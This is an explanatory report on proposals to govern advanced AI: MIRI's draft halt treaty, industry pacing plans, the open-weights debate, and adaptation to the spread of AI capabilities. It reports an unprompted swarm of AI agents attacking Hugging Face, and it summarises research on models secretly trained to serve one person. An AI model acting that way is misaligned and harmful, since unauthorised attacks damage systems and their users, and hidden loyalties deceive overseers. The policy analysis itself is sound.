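Scher and colleagues have written a draft treaty to show what a halt would involve. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could admit others later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

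The main limits apply to training compute, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
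| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would immediately prohibit training runs of a size that developers already carry out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They limit computation instead because inspectors can measure it by counting chips and hours. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

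To enforce the halt, each country would have 120 days to find its AI chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, into a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running continuously at full capacity, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24, so a developer could cheat only very slowly on an unmonitored cluster of that size.

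The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They see no alternative, because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a limit on chips alone would eventually have to cover those in people's homes. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

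Countries that stayed out of the agreement would get no AI chips or equipment for making them. Members would start with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could go further and "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. Scher and colleagues don't list those means, but they say that one superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war and that members must treat it accordingly. The draft goes well beyond the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members promise not to help others get the bomb, because its members would also promise to help stop other countries from building superintelligence, or at least not to get in the way.

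The draft doesn't try to recall existing models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using those models, and try only to prevent extensive further training. The halt would work by preventing the creation of better models.

### How a halt would end

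Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving AI safety problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. They present these as possible conditions, and a government asked to give up its most promising industry would want firmer ones.

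Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies when it has achieved its purpose. Most only provide a way for a dissatisfied country to leave. Finke then considered three criteria for ending an AI agreement. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also a weak test, because a lack of accidents under the restrictions is poor evidence that AI would be safe without them, and somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research is the closest of the three to a measure of the remaining danger, but governments may not accept the experts' judgment of that progress.

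Finke recommends settling the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw earlier with four months' notice.

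The notice period for withdrawal is four months because the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around that long. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind, acquires enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. Members should have time to stay ahead, and if they had to give a year's notice, the limit might still bind them when the outsider began training. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

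A government that wanted to resume the race could use a withdrawal clause meant for emergencies. North Korea cited American hostility when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States cited terrorists and rogue states when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A government could likewise point to somebody else's data centre and be free of the halt in four months. If extending the halt beyond its five-year term needs everyone's consent, a member that wants it to end can also refuse to agree to any conditions. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might well be too short, and they would plan for decades.

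### Pacing instead of halting

In 2026 many people inside the AI companies took up a milder idea called pacing, in which developers would keep going, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 AI company employees joined one such call in July. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) puts the number of signatures at nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The statement calls for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As with the off switch, people can support the tools before they agree on when to use them.

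Amodei went further on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

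He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

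Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His main disagreement with MIRI is over how to use the extra time for safety research that both want. He expects to learn from ever more capable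 models during that time, whereas Scher and colleagues think nobody should train them.

His account of the summer also poses a problem for the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a halt has to come before anyone trains a system that could substantially automate AI research. Once such a system has been trained, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be much more invasive. If AI is already doing a good part of this research, the draft needs tougher rules than it contains.

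On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin describes the proposal, laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

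They suggested perplexity as a measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss alone would make a poor limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training where models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Developers could also game it easily, and a cap on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

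The compute limit in the draft agreement avoids part of Kaplan's objection because it also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. But a developer that finds a better method can train a more capable model without using more compute. A count of operations would miss that improvement, which perplexity would often reveal.

### Laboratories that do not join

The pacing proposals differ most from a halt in how they treat those who refuse to comply. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin notes, their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In their statement, the employees ask for tools that would let companies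 prove they had slowed down, but such proof is no use against a company that doesn't want to slow down. Kaplan's offer to collaborate also depends on others wanting to collaborate.

Amodei gives a fuller answer in his November essay, which outlines legislation that would bind American companies to speed limits on AI that improves itself. He would seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. If cooperation failed, the controls would have to slow Chinese developers enough for American ones to slow down too. By the arithmetic above, a lead of about seven months (Finke's figure) is too short to allow a delay of a year or two unless China also slows down.

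Leicht thinks the risk would be almost as great if even one major developer refused, and says that part of the American industry is not on board. He also notes that the president might be able to use antitrust law against companies that agree to slow down together. In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute replied to Amodei that a danger as large as he describes calls for more than a coalition of democracies. The institute would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations. That might look fairer to countries outside the coalition, but certification wouldn't stop anyone who refused to comply either. Of all these proposals, only the MIRI draft sets out in any detail what members would do to a country that stayed out, which is also why it is so hard to sign.

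### Enforcement, lost benefits and political will

One objection to a halt is that it would give governments the tools of a police state. Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that the present course is far worse because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as protections against abuse.

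The reply has some force, though less than they give it. It applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys, which MIRI thinks unlikely. In their own table, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in as "mid" both for a halt and for light regulation. The draft also gives the Chinese government a say over medium-sized training runs in every member country, including at universities in democracies, so "multilateral control" will not reassure people who fear Beijing's influence over AI.

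A halt could mean giving up enormous benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would forgo useful capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets. They would reduce the loss by keeping today's applications available and exempting specialised systems, such as medical ones, that are far from superintelligence. Whether the remaining benefits are worth giving up depends mostly on how much safer the extra time would make AI. If a year or two would be enough, as Amodei hopes, a halt of several decades would lead to a great many preventable deaths for little gain in safety. If more time is needed, a halt that short would not prevent a catastrophe, even though the cures would come sooner.

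Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that place little burden on governments. Since they wrote, the heads of several leading AI companies have called for a slowdown, which is a bigger change than most people would have predicted. The American and Chinese governments, which matter most, have changed their positions much less. Leicht and Singer report that Donald Trump showed no interest in pacing and that China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering".

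Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They agreed on a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and on a dialogue about AI, scheduled for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*). Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). None of the announced measures limits training, counts chips or restricts research. An incident channel fits the first stage of MIRI's plan, and Cold War arms control also began with modest steps, but such a channel falls far short of allowing American inspectors into Chinese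 data centres.

Singer thinks Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is probably the most realistic route to a halt, but it is uncomfortable for supporters of a halt, because both governments might not be persuaded until companies had built the models the agreement was supposed to prevent.

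## The case for broad access

Restricting access and halting development both leave a few governments and companies to decide who may use advanced AI. Advocates of broad access want many people and organisations to hold capable models themselves, so that nobody can take the models away or monopolise them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an open-weight model is the only kind a user can truly own, and ownership could one day be "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs".

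### The technology companies' letter

The most widely endorsed statement of this view is the July 2026 letter that Anthropic did not sign, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It appeared on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The signatories make six main claims:

1. Open-source software shows that openness works. Code that anyone may study and change now supports most of the internet, and the American military relies on it too.
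2. Open weights widen access. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task.
3. They strengthen competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application makers, which lowers prices and keeps a few companies from pocketing the gains.
4. They give customers control. An organisation can keep its own data, adapt the model to its needs, run it wherever it likes and avoid being locked into one provider.
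5. They help defenders. Attackers will use advanced AI, so the people protecting computer networks need models of comparable ability.
6. They can make AI safer, because many outsiders can examine a model and find its faults. Thieves can steal closed models, which can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure".

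The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of a published model and can hardly trace modified versions, but they think a ban is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more compute, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

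The letter started with 25 signatories. Constantin noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that Google and OpenAI were missing. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Many signatories stand to gain. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that open-weight models could spread the use of AI and so increase sales of Nvidia's chips. But the list also includes companies that mainly buy AI, such as Siemens and Uber, and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose support is some evidence for the claim about defenders.

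Signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything, and OpenAI and Google still keep their strongest models closed. The letter also doesn't name any capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish. Amodei could agree with most of it, because his objection is to models with dangerous capabilities.

### What open models save

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, produced the best-known estimate of the savings from using open models. They studied OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many competing models and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones but did only about 10% better on standard tests, and open models usually caught up within three to six months. Even so, closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue.

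Nagle and Yue looked for customers who had used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and did better on the tests. If all of them had switched, they would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving comes to about $24.8 billion a year, or roughly 70% of all spending.

The $24.8 billion often cited as the value of open models is money that customers could have saved but didn't. Nagle and Yue also estimated that existing users of open models would lose between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year if they had to switch to closed ones. The $24.8 billion estimate assumes that only price and test scores matter, but a company that pays more for a closed model may trust the provider more, or may have found that the tests are a poor guide to its own work. Neither estimate counts models that customers run on their own machines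 or retrain for special purposes, and Nagle and Yue think these uses might be worth more than what they measured. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

Newer prices are less favorable to open models. In October 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared the cost of running one large set of tests on several models. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Fable 5. GLM-5.2 cost $712, but Grok 4.5, a closed model, cost only $640. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models in the comparison. Publishing the weights lets other companies compete to host a model, but a very large model that produces long answers is expensive for all of them to run.

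It is doubtful that competition from open models will spread the gains widely, as the signatories hope. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, found that other Chinese laboratories suffered the heaviest stock market losses when Kimi K3 appeared. Zhipu's shares fell 35% in two days and MiniMax's fell 17%, while those of Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 6.5%. Other news also moved markets that week, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the prices alone are weak evidence, but they fit his argument that open weights shift profits within the industry without removing them. Large companies keep customers because they bundle AI with other products, and because customers trust them and find it troublesome to leave. They also have enough computers to serve everybody, whereas Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers.

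People use open models in large numbers. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. Small models account for most downloads, so these totals are weak evidence of how many people run anything near the frontier. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* reports that about 63% of companies actively use open models. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, commissioned that research.

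### Keeping a model that nobody can withdraw

A hospital that sends patient records to a closed model has to trust the company that runs it. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the records never leave the building. The hardware needed to do this is getting cheaper. According to the Atlantic Council, more than thirty laptops due in the autumn of 2026 can run models with roughly 120 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 23 times as many, so private use of the strongest open models still requires a company's server room or rented machines.

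Controlling the hardware also protects users when a provider changes its mind. Companies retire old models, raise prices and change what a model will answer, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could remove a model overnight. Each provider's decisions matter more because so few providers share the market. According to Kostanyan's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026), three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the letter.

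Governments have the same worry on a larger scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that a country that depends on American or Chinese AI exposes its economy and politics to decisions made elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects meant to make a country less dependent on foreign AI. In *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), it counted 184 of them in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Most of these countries cannot afford to train a frontier model but can download one.

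Soon after the suspension of Fable 5, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". An article in Lawfare describes both as responses to the American order. A city can't build a model in a couple of days, so the order probably affected when Rio released the model and how it promoted it more than its plans to build one. But the mood did change, and at a panel that Axios covered in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy expert Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models.

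Downloading a model gives a country only partial independence. Chatham House, the British think tank, considers foreign open models significantly better for middle-sized powers than foreign closed ones, but warns that they can still create dependence. A country that has the weights still needs chips, engineers and, before long, a newer model. Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia came to rely on one Chinese supplier, and it took years and a rival Chinese supplier for the country to regain some bargaining power.

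Countries may also stop getting new models. In October 2026 China proposed adding model weights to its list of controlled exports, according to Stan's *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (2026). In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS (2026) called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. Countries could keep the models they already have, which Fable 5's customers could not do in June, but a model loses much of its value within a year or two if nobody updates it.

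Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concludes that the United States should publish strong open models. If it doesn't, he argues, other countries will run Chinese models with weaker protections. He also thinks American open models would make a safety agreement with China easier, because both governments would be restricting their own countries' models. An American proposal that restricted only Chinese products would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. This is a good point about diplomacy that supporters of restriction seldom address.

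### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who uses a closed model through a service can type questions and study the answers. With the weights, she can also observe the model's internal calculations as it runs and alter them to see what happens. She can retrain the model to test how easily its safeguards come off, and keep a copy so that anyone who doubts her results can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later. Much of the research on whether a model's stated reasons match its inner workings requires access to the weights.

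Scientists in general have moved towards open models. Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* and found about 157,000 that used a language model for research. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that used a single model family chose an open-weight one, and 87% of those that used several included at least one open-weight family. Dunivin warns against concluding that scientists have embraced open science. Recent growth comes mainly from Chinese models, and researchers at Chinese institutions have more than twice the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Many scientists may be picking what is cheap, good and available where they work.

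The benefit to safety research has a limit that the letter doesn't mention. Developers of closed models can already study their own weights, so publication mainly helps outsiders, who can study only what somebody publishes. If a dangerous behavior appears first in the most capable models, and these stay closed, independent researchers will see it months late. Publishing these models would solve this, but people worry most about their release. Publishers also usually keep the training data secret, so even someone with the weights may be unable to find out where a model learned to behave badly.

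### Misconduct by the few who hold the strongest systems

When only a few firms or governments have powerful AI systems, terrorists and careless amateurs can't do much with them, and the main danger becomes what those firms or governments might do. Many advocates of openness care more about this danger than about savings or convenience. It is also their hardest argument for supporters of restriction to answer, because better security around the model weights makes the danger worse.

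In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worked out how the seizure of power that Amodei warns of might come about. AI systems could replace the officials who keep a country running as well as the soldiers, so that nobody would be left to refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it might happen:

- A head of state or company replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him alone.
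- Somebody at a developer trains a model to look neutral while secretly serving one person. If the army adopts that model, or the developer uses it to build later ones, the secret loyalty spreads.
- A small group has exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons, and uses them before others catch up.

Broad access helps most against the risk that one group alone has advanced AI. If opposition parties, courts, newspapers and rival companies all have strong models, a group with a slightly better one gains less from it. Broad access gives citizens little protection against a leader who already commands an army of obedient machines. Open weights make a secret loyalty harder to hide, because outsiders can test the exact file for as long as they like. With a closed model, the company can quietly give one customer a different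 version. Even with open weights, outsiders may still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

Unequal access to computing also limits how far publishing a model's weights can spread power. Even if everyone has the same weights, someone who can run a million copies at once has a great advantage over someone who can run ten. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. A company can also publish one model while keeping a stronger one for itself.

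Open weights can also help an abusive government. Anthropic had leverage when it asked the Pentagon for guarantees against domestic mass surveillance because it controlled its models. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such leverage over anyone who downloads it. A dictator who cannot train a frontier model would find a free one very useful, and his police would have more computers to run it on than his opponents would. So the danger of concentrated power is a clearer reason to have many independent holders of powerful AI than to give it to everyone.

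Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent parties, publish the rules their models follow, and let auditors search for secret loyalties. A legislature, a court or an opposition party could then have the same systems as the executive without anyone putting the weights on the internet. However, the people in the best position to choose these parties are the ones the arrangement is meant to restrain.

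### Marginal risk

Advocates also argue that critics overstate the harm by comparing open models with a world that has no dangerous tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of this argument. It focuses on marginal risk, the harm that publishing a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. Publishing a model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the same instructions are in a library book.

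Kapoor and colleagues propose that anyone assessing the release of an open model should name a specific threat, estimate how bad it already is, and consider the existing defences against it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds to the threat, asks how easily people could defend against the added threat, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most were incomplete and that there was too little evidence to determine how much risk open models add.

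Suppose criminals try to break into hospital networks 1,000 times a year, and succeed 20 times with the tools they already have. The table uses invented numbers to show what different releases would add.

| Model published | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| A strong model, the first of its kind | 20 | 60 | 40 |
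| The same strong model, after a rival has published one nearly as good | 58 | 60 | 2 |

If criminals using a weak model broke into 22 hospitals, but would have broken into 20 without it, the model would account for only two of the attacks. Advocates of broad access made roughly this argument about the models of 2023. As models improve, the same reasoning can support restricting access, because a model that does what no existing tool can do may triple the number of successful attacks. When the US Commerce Department wrote export rules for model weights in January 2025, it exempted published weights because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", wording that rightly allowed for the balance to change. The next administration dropped those rules within months.

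The last row shows a weakness in the test. Once a rival has published a similar model, publishing another adds almost nothing, so each developer can truthfully say that its release is harmless. Suppose ten developers publish one after another, each with a slightly better model that adds four successful attacks. A regulator who allows any release that adds fewer than five would allow all ten, and successful attacks would rise from 20 to 60. Marginal risk is the right measure of whether one release makes things worse, but a government that cares about the total also has to decide how much risk it will accept from all releases together.

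### Replies from supporters of restriction

Defenders use the same models, and the signatories expect them to benefit. In the example, the strong model raises successful attacks from 20 to 60. Hospitals end up safer than before only if they use it to close the security holes behind more than two-thirds of those 60 attacks, leaving fewer than 20 that succeed. A large company might manage that, but a small hospital with one overworked technician probably wouldn't, even with a free model. Evidence is needed to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more in practice.

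The marginal test should also apply to the benefits. If the hospital could have found the same holes through a closed service, publishing the weights gives it little new. The criminals gain more, because a service might have refused their requests or closed their accounts. But if the service doesn't cover the hospital's country, or the hospital can't send its data abroad, publication may help it a great deal. Advocates who count only the extra harm from a release, but all the good that open models do, are using two different standards, and so are critics who count all the harm but only the extra good.

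Supporters of restriction add that a developer who keeps a model closed out of needless caution can publish it later, but nobody can undo a publication. Testing before release can't entirely remove this problem, because people keep finding ways to make old models more capable by retraining them or connecting them to better software. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for the first model with a new and dangerous ability. It is much weaker once an equally capable model is available to everyone, because waiting then deprives users of the model's benefits and protects almost nobody.

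Hedlin would address these dangers by making better open models. He wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. Researchers would look for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model altogether and build guardrails that users can't easily strip out. If that worked, much of the case against open weights would disappear. Until then, a government that follows his plan must be willing to withhold the money when no model meets the safety standard, even if China is ahead.

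Another reply is that people can have broad access to a capable model without having its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several levels of access between a secret model and a fully open one. For example, customers can send requests to a closed model from their own software, and some developers also let them fine-tune it, or train it further for their own purposes. Cheap subscriptions and public funding could bring such a service to most people who would ever use a frontier model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, which would let developers open some models more widely than others.

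For students, small businesses and most programmers, a good service is nearly as useful as the weights and much easier to use. Developers could also give selected safety researchers deeper access, though a researcher who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to embarrass it. A service can't replace the weights for someone who has to keep data on their own machines or repeat an experiment years later. It also doesn't help a government that fears being cut off, because no provider subject to American law can credibly promise a foreign customer that the June suspension won't happen again.

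## The case for preparing for the spread of capabilities

Some people would like fewer actors to hold dangerous AI but doubt that anyone can restrict access for long. They expect a capability that only two or three companies have today to reach almost everybody within a few years. They think policy can delay this spread but not prevent it, so they want most of the effort to go into preparing society to withstand it.

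### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the case for restriction. She shares the fear of Hendrycks and colleagues that terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe, but disagrees that strict nonproliferation is the only way to prevent it.

Toner's reason for preparing is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast. A government can follow the frontier by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But to keep people from getting AI help to make smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability that takes less money and fewer chips to reach every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment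 plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models' skills into common security software, and plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas as sketches.

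The two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay wide availability and to forecast the capability before it appears. Both help only organizations that use the extra time to prepare. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace their weakest computer systems, and criminals will get a new capability six months after it first appears. Hospitals that start work on the day it appears will be exposed for 12 months. If they started six months earlier because of a forecast, they would be exposed for six months, and delaying the spread by another six months would remove the exposure.

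### Avoiding, defending against and remedying an attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how to prepare. It describes a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, and someone uses it dangerously, causing initial harm that leads to wider damage. Nonproliferation targets development and spread, while adaptation takes those as given and targets the later steps.

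One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electrical grid. Measures to avoid the attack make it harder or riskier to attempt. Governments could agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at spotting intruders who are already inside a network. Defensive measures make an attempt less likely to succeed. The grid's operator could use AI to find and close its own security holes, or another operator could warn it about the method. If the attack works, remedies limit the damage. Hospitals can switch to backup power, engineers who have practised restarting the grid can do so quickly, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

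None of these measures will work perfectly, but they don't have to, because their effects multiply. Suppose the spread of AI makes attempts four times as common and doubles each attempt's chance of success, so that expected damage rises eightfold. Measures that halved the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each success would together return expected damage to its original level.

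Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying new risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they worked. Societies have done this before, but slowly. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI allows much less time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later a company called Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

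### Nonproliferation as a single point of failure

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that nonproliferation usually makes society less safe in the long run because it is brittle. If a single barrier keeps dangerous models away from attackers, a leak of the weights or a cheaper way of training removes the protection all at once, and people who trusted the barrier will have built few other defenses. Like the signatories of the July letter, they also worry about relying on a few models, a danger they compare to the worms that once spread through the world's Windows computers.

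In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. They point out that the internet became safer without any limits on who could own a computer. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

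This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but it doesn't show that restrictions are useless while they work. Resilience also has a weakness, because it depends on legislatures, agencies, utilities, hospitals and software companies all doing their part. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has been bad at this. They think officials prefer to act against AI companies partly because the executive branch can do so alone. For example, the June suspension of Fable 5 took only one letter, but the country's hospital networks can't be repaired that way.

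Resilience has an advantage over chip controls and a halt because a country can adapt without anyone else's agreement. Countries also have a selfish reason to adapt. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that comes second in developing advanced AI could still end up ahead if it loses less to accidents and misuse. This argument should appeal even to governments that have no interest in global safety.

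### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to choose which technologies to speed up, and to put their effort into those that protect more than they threaten and that work without handing more power to a central authority.

He explains the long name by describing what happens without each part. If people spread powerful technology and neglect defence, they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. If they centralise defence, the centre may itself become the danger. If they try to stop technological progress, whoever cheats gets ahead.

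Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out in two months. The arithmetic is plausible if the filters work well. If those 60% infected nobody, transmission would fall by 60%, enough to stop a virus that would otherwise spread to fewer than 2.5 people per case. For a virus that would spread to ten people per case in unfiltered air, the filters would first have to prevent three-quarters of infections.

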